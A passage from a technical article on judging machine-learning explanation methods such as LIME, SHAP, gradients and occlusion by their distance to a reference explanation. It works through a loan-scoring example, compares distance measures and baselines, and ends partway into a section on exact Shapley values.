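# Judging explanation methods by their distance to a reference explanation

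## What explanation methods produce and why they need a reference

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. A bank can train one on the records of past borrowers, give it a new applicant's details, and use the number it returns, called a prediction, to decide whether to lend. A loan officer can see how the number arose if the model is a short formula, but if it is a neural network with millions of parameters, neither she nor the people who trained it can. Explanation methods are procedures meant to address this problem. Each takes a model and one of its outputs and returns an account of what produced that output.

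Most often the account is a feature attribution: one number per input feature, stating how much that feature contributed. A feature may be a column in a table, a word in a text or a patch of an image. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that six methods then in use all produce the same kind of object, a sum

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$$

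in which $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_i$ is the feature's attribution. The procedures for assigning the weights vary, but the end result, as *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) notes, is always a vector of weights. Vectors can stand side by side in a table, and a very small table is enough to show them disagreeing.

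### Five methods on one loan decision

Suppose the bank's model is as simple as a model can be:

score = 0.1 × income + 0.5 × years in current job − 0.2 × debts

with income and debts in thousands of euros. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 4. An applicant with an income of 40, two years in the job and debts of 10 scores 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, and the bank turns her down. The average applicant has an income of 50, six years in the job and debts of 12, and scores 5.6.

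*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes many copies of the input, removes a random selection of features from each, and records the model's output on every copy. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as the attributions. The user limits how many features may appear, so an explanation of a long text can consist of ten words.

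SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, starts from the average prediction, which is the expected output when no feature is known. It then adds the features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. These changes depend on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages them over all orders. Each feature's average is its Shapley value, and these values sum to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

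A plain gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used gradients to draw saliency maps, which highlight the areas of an image that count towards a given class.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a starting point $x'$ as well as the input $x$. The method moves in a straight line from one to the other, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance that the feature has travelled:

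$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Occlusion is the most direct of the five. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered one portion of an image at a time and observed how the classifier's output changed. For a table of numbers, we can instead replace one feature at a time, say with zero, and record the drop in the score.

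For a linear model, all of these have closed forms. The gradient is the weight $w_i$. Occlusion to zero and integrated gradients from zero both give $w_i x_i$. If the features are independent, SHAP gives $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's average.

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Plain gradient | Occlusion and integrated gradients, from zero | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
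| Income | 40 | 50 | 0.1 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Years in job | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Debts | 10 | 12 | −0.2 | −2.0 | 0.4 |

LIME has no column of its own because its output depends on how a feature is removed. If removed features are set to zero, LIME (with no cap on the number of features) reproduces the occlusion column. If they are set to their averages, it reproduces the SHAP column.

Both figures for the applicant's income are correct, since her 40,000 euros adds four points compared with having no income and subtracts one compared with the average applicant's income. The gradient column shows the effect of one more unit of income, so it depends on the unit. If income is given in euros instead of thousands of euros, the 0.1 becomes 0.0001, while the other columns stay the same.

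Interactions between features are another source of disagreement. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives each feature half the credit. From (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second feature, since only that feature has changed. Occlusion to zero gives each feature a full 1, because setting either one to zero makes the product zero, so the attributions add up to twice the output.

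Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two such explanations is correct is "usually ill-posed", because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one wants an attribution to have. This seriously challenges any attempt to rank the methods. But a bank still needs some standard outside the methods, because it has to give the applicant a reason and can't hand her three columns. A researcher who proposes a sixth method needs one too, to show that it improves on the other five.

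### Faithful and plausible

A viewer can't tell whether an explanation is correct just by looking at it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate explanations, illustrates this with a picture of a bird and a heatmap that highlights the wrong part of the picture. The viewer can't tell whether the explanation method failed or correctly showed that the model relies on that part. The same doubt applies to a heatmap that highlights the bird.

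A viewer might be judging an explanation's faithfulness or its plausibility. Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local faithfulness, a match with the model's behaviour near the input being explained. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation matches what people expect or find convincing. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. When they used LIME to explain one of its predictions, the explanation included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers that have nothing to do with religion. This explanation was implausible, but it was probably faithful to the classifier, because "Posting"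 occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Measuring against a reference

One response to the missing standard is to supply it by choice. The evaluation then has four steps.

1. The evaluator chooses a reference explanation, the one to treat as correct for each input.
2. She brings the reference and the method's output to a common form, for example by scaling both to the same range or by reducing both to an order of importance.
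3. She computes a distance between them, for which several formulas compete.
4. She averages the distance over many inputs and ranks the methods, nearest first.

We can try this on the loan applicant, although a single input does not give an average distance. We take the SHAP column as the reference, rank the features in each column by absolute value, and define the distance as the number of feature pairs whose order is reversed relative to the reference. The reference order is years, income, debts. The gradient's order is years, debts, income, which reverses one pair. Occlusion's order is income, debts, years, which reverses two, so the gradient is closer to the reference for this applicant.

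Distance to a reference is attractive because it gives a single scale for methods that work in very different ways. LIME fits a regression, gradient methods compute derivatives, and occlusion deletes parts of the input in turn. LIME has its own quality score, which measures how well the fitted line matches the model on the sampled copies, but a gradient has no fitted line to score. Distance to a reference can be computed for any method whose output has a comparable form.

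All of this assumes that the reference is right. Suppose the evaluator computes her reference Shapley values by replacing an unknown feature with zero instead of its average. For a linear model, those values are $w_i x_i$, the same as the occlusion column. Occlusion is now at distance zero, the gradient puts all three pairs of features in the opposite order from the reference, and the ranking of methods is reversed, although the model, the applicant and the distance measure are the same. She could not tell from the distances whether the reference was right. A small distance means that a method resembles the reference, so if the reference is wrong, the nearest method shares its mistakes and a more faithful method gets a larger distance.

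### Three meanings of "baseline"

Much of the literature calls the reference explanation the "ground truth" or the "baseline". "Baseline" also has two other meanings in this field, and papers seldom specify which one is meant.

A baseline input is the set of values that replace "removed" features, such as the zero and the average in the loan example or the starting point of integrated gradients. It is an input to the model, whereas a reference explanation is an output to aim for. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the roughly neutral value that a feature would take if it were missing, and shows how easily a conventional choice of baseline can be wrong. Zero can pass for absent information in an image, where it is a black pixel, but in a column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, it is one of the categories.

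Haug and colleagues tried six kinds of baseline input with four attribution methods on five tabular datasets. They masked the features that each attribution ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's performance fell, where a steeper fall indicates a better attribution. All four methods were very sensitive to the choice of baseline. Averages over a sample of the training data, constants, and copies of the input with Gaussian noise did well, while uniform random values and the most distant data point did poorly, but no baseline was best in every case. The test ignores interactions between features, as Haug and colleagues acknowledge, so it is stronger evidence that the baseline matters than of how the baselines rank.

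The third baseline is a random explanation, which serves as a lower anchor. Few metrics come with a threshold for "good", so a distance of 0.3 means little without knowing the distance for a random explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues advise comparing with naive or random explanations for this reason. Haug and colleagues use "baseline" in two senses when they write that some of their baselines "often struggled to outperform the random baseline".

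Of the three, the baseline input causes the most hidden error, because it affects the evaluation as well as the explanation. A deletion test replaces an input's features with those of the baseline input, starting with the features ranked most important, and adds up the model's outputs along the way; a low total counts as evidence of faithfulness. An insertion test starts from the baseline input and restores the features in the same order, so a high total is good. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) ran the deletion test on a standard image classifier with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 images, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the baseline input. Insertion rankings looked much steadier across 11 baseline inputs, but 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, so the steadiness may reflect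 how the model handles such images.

Picard and colleagues also show that even a linear model can produce this effect. With zero as the baseline input, removing features in descending order of $w_i x_i$ gives the lowest deletion total, so occlusion and integrated gradients are optimal. For the loan applicant, the occlusion order (income, years, debts) gives scores of −1, −2 and 0, a total of −3, while the gradient order (years, income, debts) gives 2, −2 and 0, a total of 0. If the test instead adds random noise to each feature, only the weight $w_i$ matters, not the feature's value. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient is then optimal for noise between 0 and 1, but their proof seems to contain a sign error. Such noise is positive on average, so it raises the score wherever the weight is positive, and the gradient order gives the highest total instead of the lowest. The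 result does hold for noise with a negative average. The main conclusion still holds, because orders based on $w_i x_i$ and on $w_i$ generally differ, so no attribution can be optimal for both tests on every input.

### Other ways to evaluate an explanation

Dembinsky and colleagues provide the best available survey of the alternatives. They last searched the databases in January 2025, reviewed 1,459 papers, and kept the 362 that proposed a new metric or a new variant of an existing one. These papers contained more than 400 metrics, which the survey sorts into 41 groups. Half of the groups are based on five papers or fewer, and eight are based on a single paper.

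Perturbation tests such as deletion and insertion are the second-largest group, with 75 papers. They need no reference explanation because they measure how the model's output changes when features are removed or added. Their weaknesses are the baseline input and redundancy. If two features carry the same information, removing one may not change the output, even if the model uses it heavily.

Robustness tests check whether similar inputs receive similar explanations; the main group of these tests has 19 papers. Stability is desirable, but a method that returned the same numbers for every input would pass perfectly.

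The survey's count covers only metrics that run without human subjects, so it excludes user studies. Dembinsky and colleagues still call human evaluation the gold standard for judging whether an explanation helps anyone. But human evaluation is a poor way to measure faithfulness, because people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely.

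Papers that compare explanations with a reference fall into several of the survey's 41 groups. The largest of all the groups, with 119 papers, uses datasets with a known answer, either because people have marked the relevant parts of each input or because the experimenter built the data so that only certain features could matter. In two other groups, 12 papers explain a transparent model and check the explanation against the model's visible workings, and 19 compare explanations with one another. These three groups account for 150 of the 548 entries in the survey's table, where a paper counts once for every group it contributes to.

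## How the distance between two explanations is measured

An evaluator who has chosen a reference explanation still needs a formula for the distance between it and each method's output. On the companion website to Dembinsky and colleagues' survey, a single symbol stands for "a generic dissimilarity function", and the evaluator has to choose the specific function. That choice can determine which method ranks first, as a case with four features shows.

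| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Method A | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Method B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0 |

Method A's values all have the right sign and are in the right proportion to one another, but they are half the size they should be. Method B is close on the two large features but has the wrong sign on the third.

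### Decisions that come before the formula

The sign of an attribution shows whether a feature raised or lowered the output, while its absolute value shows only how much the feature mattered. If the evaluator compares absolute values, she will miss method B's mistake on feature 3, since 0.1 and −0.1 become the same number. She can also check signs separately. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, a 2024 paper on private models, measures the share of features whose signs differ and drops any explanation method above 15%. Method B would be dropped because it gets one sign in four wrong.

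Scale is harder to settle because methods produce numbers in different units. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 24 of the 25 data scientists interviewed thought that raw values from different methods were not directly comparable. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) avoids comparing raw values because LIME keeps only ten features by default, which tends to raise the value it assigns to each.

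The usual remedy is to rescale both explanations, for example by dividing each by the sum of its absolute values. This makes method A identical to the reference and leaves B unchanged, so A is now closer to the reference under any distance that gives the two methods different values. Whether this is fair depends on what the reference's numbers mean. If they are contributions to a credit score, in points, then A has understated every contribution by half, and rescaling hides that error.

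Min–max scaling maps the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1. It turns the signed reference into (1, 0.57, 0, 0.14), so the feature with no effect gets a positive score and the one that lowered the output gets 0. Taking absolute values before scaling avoids this problem. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) does so for the time-series explanations it displays.

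With images, the evaluator also has to choose whether to compare explanations by pixel or by segment. Gradient methods give a number for each pixel, while LIME usually gives one for each segment. To compare them by segment, the evaluator can add up or average the pixel values within each one, though adding favours large segments. If the evaluator compares them by pixel, two maps that trace the same outline one pixel apart may not overlap at all.

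She must also decide whether to compare all the features of one input or one feature across many inputs. In the loan example, occlusion to zero and SHAP differ on any one feature by the same constant, $w_i \bar{x}_i$, for every applicant, so their values for that feature correlate perfectly across applicants. Yet the two methods rank the refused applicant's features differently. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) reports the same pattern in simulations with neural networks. With suitably scaled data, most methods other than plain gradients correlated strongly with each feature's true contribution over 1,000 test inputs. Koenen and Wright conclude that methods rank features differently mainly because they use different baseline inputs.

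### Differences and angles

Write $r$ for the reference, $e$ for the method's explanation and $n$ for the number of features. The Euclidean distance and the absolute difference are

$$d_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (e_i - r_i)^2}, \qquad d_1 = \sum_i |e_i - r_i|.$$

Method B is closer to the reference than method A by both Euclidean distance (0.21 against 0.34) and absolute difference (0.30 against 0.50). Euclidean distance squares the errors, so one large error counts more than several small ones. Otherwise, both measures consider only the size of each error. Moving a feature from −0.1 to 0.1 counts the same as moving one from 0.6 to 0.4, although only the first move reverses what the applicant would be told. Both measures also favour explanations with values near zero. For example, an explanation of four zeros is 0.68 from the reference by Euclidean distance, which is closer than an explanation that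 gives large values to the wrong features.

The evaluator can restrict the sum to the most important features. *RankingSHAP* (2024), a paper on explaining search rankings, uses the absolute difference and also has a version that counts only the top $k$ features of the reference.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two explanations and ignores their length:

$$\cos(e, r) = \frac{\sum_i e_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}$$

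Method A points in the same direction as the reference, so its cosine similarity is 1.00, while B's is 0.95. This reverses the order of the two methods. B loses little for giving feature 3 the wrong sign, because that feature contributes little to the sum in the numerator. Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each explanation's mean, so it also ignores a constant added to every feature.

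*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* rejects cosine similarity for images because random vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. This objection seems weak, since it gives the score a known baseline of about zero for unrelated maps. The bigger problem is that small values are hard to interpret. For random maps of 224 by 224 pixels with signed values centred on zero, the cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.004, so a cosine of 0.05 is far above chance even though the two maps have almost nothing in common.

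### Rankings

Ranks avoid the problem of scale because they discard the numbers and keep only the order. If there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in the two explanations. Kendall's correlation, $\tau$, is the number of feature pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs.

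In the example, if we rank by signed value, feature 4 (0) ranks above feature 3 (−0.1) in the reference. Method A keeps that order, but method B reverses it, so B scores 0.80 on Spearman's correlation and 0.67 on Kendall's. If we rank by absolute value, both methods score 1 on both measures.

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues that ranks may suit tabular data best, because users see the features in a list sorted by importance, but it leaves open which similarity measure is best. Readers also look at the top of such a list more than the bottom, and neither correlation accounts for this. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) gives the example of a list running from a to z. Swapping a and b lowers Kendall's correlation exactly as much as swapping y and z, and because the list is so long, the correlation stays at 0.99 after either swap.

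Several variants give more weight to the top-ranked features. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) weights both rank distances by the size of the attributions. Rank-biased overlap compares the top feature of each list, then the top two, the top three and so on, giving less weight to each longer list. Spearman's footrule is simpler and adds up the absolute differences in rank, without favouring the top features. *RankingSHAP* uses it instead of Kendall's correlation because it is easy to interpret.

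Short lists cause a further problem, since a feature that is missing from one of them has no rank there. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) handles this in the footrule by charging half the length of the list for each missing feature. Zeros are awkward too, because they produce ties. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, use the version of Kendall's correlation that allows for ties:

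$$\tau_b = \frac{p-q}{\sqrt{(p+q+t)(p+q+u)}}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ count the pairs in the same and in opposite orders, while $t$ and $u$ count the ties in each ranking.

### Agreement on the top features

Krishna and colleagues built their scores from what the data scientists told them they look for when they compare explanations. Let $T_k(e)$ be the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions in $e$. Feature agreement is the share that the two lists have in common:

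$$\frac{|T_k(e) \cap T_k(r)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both, and signed rank agreement requires both conditions. All three still divide by $k$. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, taken over a set of features that the user selects, such as salary and credit score. Without ties it equals $(\tau+1)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, so the two scores carry the same information. The sixth score is Spearman's correlation on the selected features.

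With $k = 3$, method A scores 1 on all of these measures. Method B scores 1 for features and ranks but only 0.67 for signs and signed ranks. With $k = 2$, feature 3 drops out and B scores 1 on all of them.

Rank agreement is also very strict. If the reference order is a, b, c, d and a method returns d, a, b, c, rank agreement is 0 because every feature has changed position. However, feature agreement over all four features is 1, and half of the feature pairs are still in the right order.

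Some references mark a set of relevant features, $R$, without saying how much each one matters. The evaluator can then use overlap scores:

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{|T_k(e) \cap R|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall at } k = \frac{|T_k(e) \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|T_k(e) \cap R|}{|T_k(e) \cup R|}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index. Precision can't reach 1 if $k$ is larger than the relevant set, and recall can't reach 1 if $k$ is smaller. When both sets have $k$ members, precision, recall and feature agreement are equal, but IoU is lower. Two lists that share half their features have a feature agreement of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.33, so readers comparing figures from two papers have to check which measure each paper used.

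Once a feature is on the list, the size of its attribution does not affect any of these scores. A method that puts 90% of its weight on one feature can have the same top five as a method that spreads its weight evenly.

### Explanations as distributions

Researchers who predict where people look in a picture compare heatmaps all the time, and evaluators of explanations have borrowed their measures. They take absolute values and scale each map to sum to 1, so that it becomes a distribution of importance. The SIM similarity is the amount that the two distributions share:

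$$\text{SIM} = \sum_i \min(e_i, r_i)$$

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical maps. Method A scores 1 and method B 0.95. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the two distributions by ratios:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i r_i \log\frac{r_i}{e_i + \epsilon}$$

The divergence is zero for A and 0.006 for B, where lower is better. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, but it can dominate the result. If a method assigns zero weight to a feature with a weight of 0.3 in the reference, that feature alone adds 6.5 to the divergence when $\epsilon$ is $10^{-10}$ and 3.1 when $\epsilon$ is $10^{-5}$. The divergence is asymmetric, so swapping the method and the reference changes the result.

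The area under the ROC curve (AUC) requires a reference that divides features into relevant and irrelevant. The ROC curve plots the share of relevant features that score above a threshold against the share of irrelevant features that do, for every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

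Choosing between signed and absolute values is especially risky with AUC. If features 1 to 3 count as relevant and we keep the signs, method A scores 0.67 because its −0.05 falls below the irrelevant feature's 0. The reference also scores only 0.67, while method B scores 1 because it has a wrong sign. With absolute values, all three score 1.

The standard comparison of these measures is a gaze-prediction paper by Bylinskii and colleagues, *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016). According to the summary of its findings in *A Deep Spatial Contextual Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Network for Saliency Detection* (2016), SIM and the Kullback–Leibler divergence penalise missed regions most heavily, while AUC overlooks false alarms with low values. Unlike the other measures, the earth mover's distance takes position into account. It measures how far importance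 would have to move to turn one map into the other, so a near miss scores better than a distant one.

Measures can also disagree about explanations of real models. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared six methods on silhouettes of artificial birds, using the effect of removing each body part as the reference. LIME scored worst on SIM (0.29, against 0.38 for the best method) but best on AUC (0.93) and Kullback–Leibler divergence. Integrated gradients tied for the best SIM, but its AUC was 0.51, about chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute LIME's AUC to its segmentation step, which separates the bird from the background. LIME could therefore find the bird without finding the parts that mattered. The SIM scores varied so much between images that the 0.09 gap is much weaker evidence than the gap in AUC.

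### The same two methods under different measures

| Measure | Method A | Method B | Closer to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.34 | 0.21 | B |
| Euclidean distance after scaling | 0 | 0.21 | A |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.95 | A |
| Spearman, signed values | 1.00 | 0.80 | A |
| Spearman, absolute values | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| Feature agreement, top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
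| Sign agreement, top 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | A |
| SIM | 1.00 | 0.95 | A |
| AUC, signed values | 0.67 | 1.00 | B |

Using a generic distance means taking a position on what matters in an explanation. Raw Euclidean distance measures the size of the error, and a wrong sign matters only as far as it changes that size. A bank that has to tell an applicant what counted against her should care more about signs, and would choose A. An auditor who wants to know how many points each feature contributed might choose B, but would have to accept one contribution with the wrong sign.

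Plain gradients can score badly on one reasonable measure and well on another. In Koenen and Wright's simulations, their correlation with the true contributions of continuous features was scattered around zero. But when effects were linear, they picked out the ten features that mattered from a list of twenty almost perfectly. This is because a linear model's gradient is the same for every input, so it can't vary with a feature's contribution, but it is zero for features with no effect and nonzero for the others.

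### Anchors for a raw distance

We can compare methods A and B with chance by shuffling the reference's own four numbers. The 24 possible orders have an average Euclidean distance of 0.72 from the reference and an average cosine of 0.35. An inverted explanation, which gives the highest number to the feature that had the lowest and so on, is (−0.1, 0, 0.6, 0.3). Its distance is 1.08 and its cosine is −0.26. Both methods are much better than chance, and the difference between them is small by comparison.

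The score that random explanations get varies by formula. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, which might look like a good result. *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024) warns that overlap scores rise artificially as $k$ approaches the number of features. In one comparison, Krishna and colleagues took the top five features from a dataset with seven. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, and random lists agree on 71% on average. Random explanations would score 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement, 0.36 on sign agreement (if both signs are equally likely) and 0.14 on rank agreement. So chance alone could make feature agreement higher than rank agreement on this dataset.

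Stassin and colleagues tested 14 metrics by applying them to nine explanation methods and three deliberately useless dummies, on 2,000 images from each of two datasets. The dummies were a random map, an edge-detection filter and a blob in the centre of the image. None depends on the model, so a faithfulness metric should rank them near the bottom. No faithfulness metric did so consistently. Two gave the random map a good rank for one type of network, and another ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on the other.

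Stassin and colleagues also checked whether the metrics agreed, and counted two as potentially redundant if their Kendall correlation exceeded 0.9. Only one pair of conciseness metrics and one pair of stability metrics met this threshold. No two faithfulness metrics were significantly correlated across all models and datasets. Most of the 14 metrics don't use a reference explanation, so these results don't carry over directly to distances, but the dummies do and take almost no effort to add.

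Choosing a dummy takes some thought, because a useless explanation can score well on some metrics. The central blob never changes, so it scores perfectly on stability. The random map changes every time, so it does well on tests that check whether an explanation changes when the model's weights do.

A single random explanation is also a noisy baseline. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) proposes subtracting the inverted explanation's quality score from the original's instead. Inverting reverses the ranking of the values, so (0.1, −0.1, 9, 4) becomes (4, 9, −0.1, 0.1). A large difference suggests that the original ranking is much better than average, and a difference near zero suggests that it is no better than most.

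To test this, they computed a deletion-type score for every possible order of the features in two small datasets, one with nine features and one with ten (more than 3.6 million orders). On the larger dataset, the gap kept 85% of pairs of explanations in the same order as the original score. Subtracting the average score of random explanations took more than six of them to do as well, whereas using the inverse takes only one extra evaluation. On larger datasets, the inverse again beat a single random explanation, though by very little when the features were individual pixels.

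The inverse also did well with several measures that compare an explanation with a marked region, which are closer to the subject here. For AUC, it raised the Kendall correlation with the original score by 0.496. Reversing an explanation turns an AUC of $a$ into $1 - a$, so the gap is $2a - 1$, which is the same score on a different scale. Subtracting a fresh random score each time adds noise, which for normally distributed scores would reduce the correlation from 1 to about 0.5. This noise therefore accounts for practically the whole gain. An evaluator can avoid it without the inverse by averaging the scores of a batch of random explanations for each input and subtracting the same average from every method's score.

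The reference may vary as well. Many references come from random sampling, and computing them twice gives two different answers. If the sampling error $\eta$ averages zero and is independent of the method's explanation, then

$$E\,\lVert e - (r + \eta)\rVert^2 = \lVert e - r\rVert^2 + E\,\lVert \eta \rVert^2.$$

Even a perfect method would have a distance above zero, and the evaluator can estimate this distance by recomputing the reference several times. Noise affects rankings more, because it can swap features with similar values. An error of just over 0.1 on feature 3 would lift it above feature 4, and the recomputed reference would then have a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the original, the same as method B's score.

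The methods under test have sampling errors too. Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. In the bird experiment, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues gave LIME 1,500 samples and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, only 25. Some of KernelSHAP's distance from the reference may therefore come from using too few samples.

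### Rules, concepts and free text

All these formulas need two lists of numbers, or two sets, over the same features. According to DFKI's site, researchers have reported comparisons with a trusted explanation method only for feature attributions. Other kinds of explanation would first need a suitable similarity measure, and there is no accepted common measure for rules, concepts and free text.

An evaluator can compare the features that two rules name or the cases that they cover, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. For example, the loan refusal rules "income below 45,000" and "income below 20,000" are identical by feature overlap because both name income, but they apply to very different groups of people. A rule about years in the job names a different feature, but it might cover almost the same applicants as one of the income rules.

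Concept explanations attribute a prediction to concepts such as stripes or a wheel, rather than to individual pixels. If two methods find their own concepts, the evaluator has to match the concepts in one explanation to those in the other before comparing any numbers. The matches may not be one-to-one, since one method's "wheel" may cover another's "tyre" and "spokes".

Counting shared words is a poor way to measure the distance between two free-text explanations. "Her short time in the job counted against her" and "two years' employment was too little" share no words but give much the same reason. Changing "against" to "for" in the first explanation reverses its meaning but leaves every other word the same. A language model could judge the similarity in meaning instead, but then the distance would depend on a second model whose judgements also need checking.

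## Exact Shapley values as the reference

DFKI describes Shapley values on its site as a common reference and lists five studies, published between 2019 and 2024, that measured feature attributions against SHAP estimates. These estimates contain errors, so a method's distance from them reflects both their errors and the method's. A research group in Toulouse avoided this problem by computing exact Shapley values over every subset of the features.

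### The formula and its weights

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is feature $i$'s marginal contribution, the change it makes when it joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the features after it.

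In a Shapley value with four features, a feature's contribution on its own has a weight of 1/4. Its contribution when added to one other feature, or to a pair of others, has a weight of 1/12 for each such subset, and its contribution when added to all three others has a weight of 1/4. There are three single features and three pairs, so each subset size has a total weight of 1/4, or $1/n$ with $n$ features.

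The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the members. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the usual argument for using it on models, which is that no other attribution method meets these four conditions:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the prediction and the output with no features known.
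- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every subset get equal attributions.
- Null feature: a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Only one attribution method satisfies these conditions. Take a value function that equals 1 if all the features in some set $T$ are known and 0 otherwise. The null condition gives zero to features outside $T$. Symmetry gives equal shares to those inside it, and efficiency makes the shares add up to 1, so each is $1/|T|$. Every value function (once we subtract its value for the empty set) is a weighted sum of functions of this form, so additivity determines its attributions too. For example, the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), with unknown features set to zero, has this form with both features in $T$, so each gets a half.

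Rejecting one of the conditions can lead to a different reference. The Banzhaf value, for example, gives every subset the same weight and does not satisfy efficiency. If the output is 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the Banzhaf values leave a quarter of the output unassigned. Davila-Pena, Saavedra-Nieves and Casas-Méndez, in *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems*, base their measure of influence on the Banzhaf value.

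### Choosing a value function

The four conditions constrain the step from $v$ to the attributions. They don't determine how to get $v$ from a model, which normally needs all its features before it can return anything. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) makes the point that one must define a value function before computing any Shapley values. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) draws the awkward conclusion that there are many Shapley values for the same prediction, despite the uniqueness result. Three value functions matter most here:

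- Retraining: train a new model on the features in $S$ alone and use its output.
- Perturbation: keep the original model, hold the features in $S$ at their present values, and average the output over values of the other features drawn without regard to $S$.
- Conditioning: keep the original model, but average only over values of the other features that occur together with the present values of $S$.

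Retraining and conditioning agree in the ideal case where the model's output is the true expected outcome, $f(x) = E[Y \mid x]$, and the learner is perfect. Averaging the model's output over inputs that share the known values then gives $E[Y \mid x_S]$, which is also what a perfect learner trained on $S$ alone would return. Real learners aren't perfect, so the two can differ in practice.

Perturbation is the easiest of the three to work out for a linear model. The attribution is $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, as for the loan applicant, even if the features are correlated.

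Each version also depends on a population. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues note that the definition of the SHAP score relies on a probability distribution over the inputs. The exact contribution of the refused loan applicant's income is −1 against the average of 50,000 euros, but +1 if the bank compares her with applicants at a branch where the average is 30,000.

### The "complete" method

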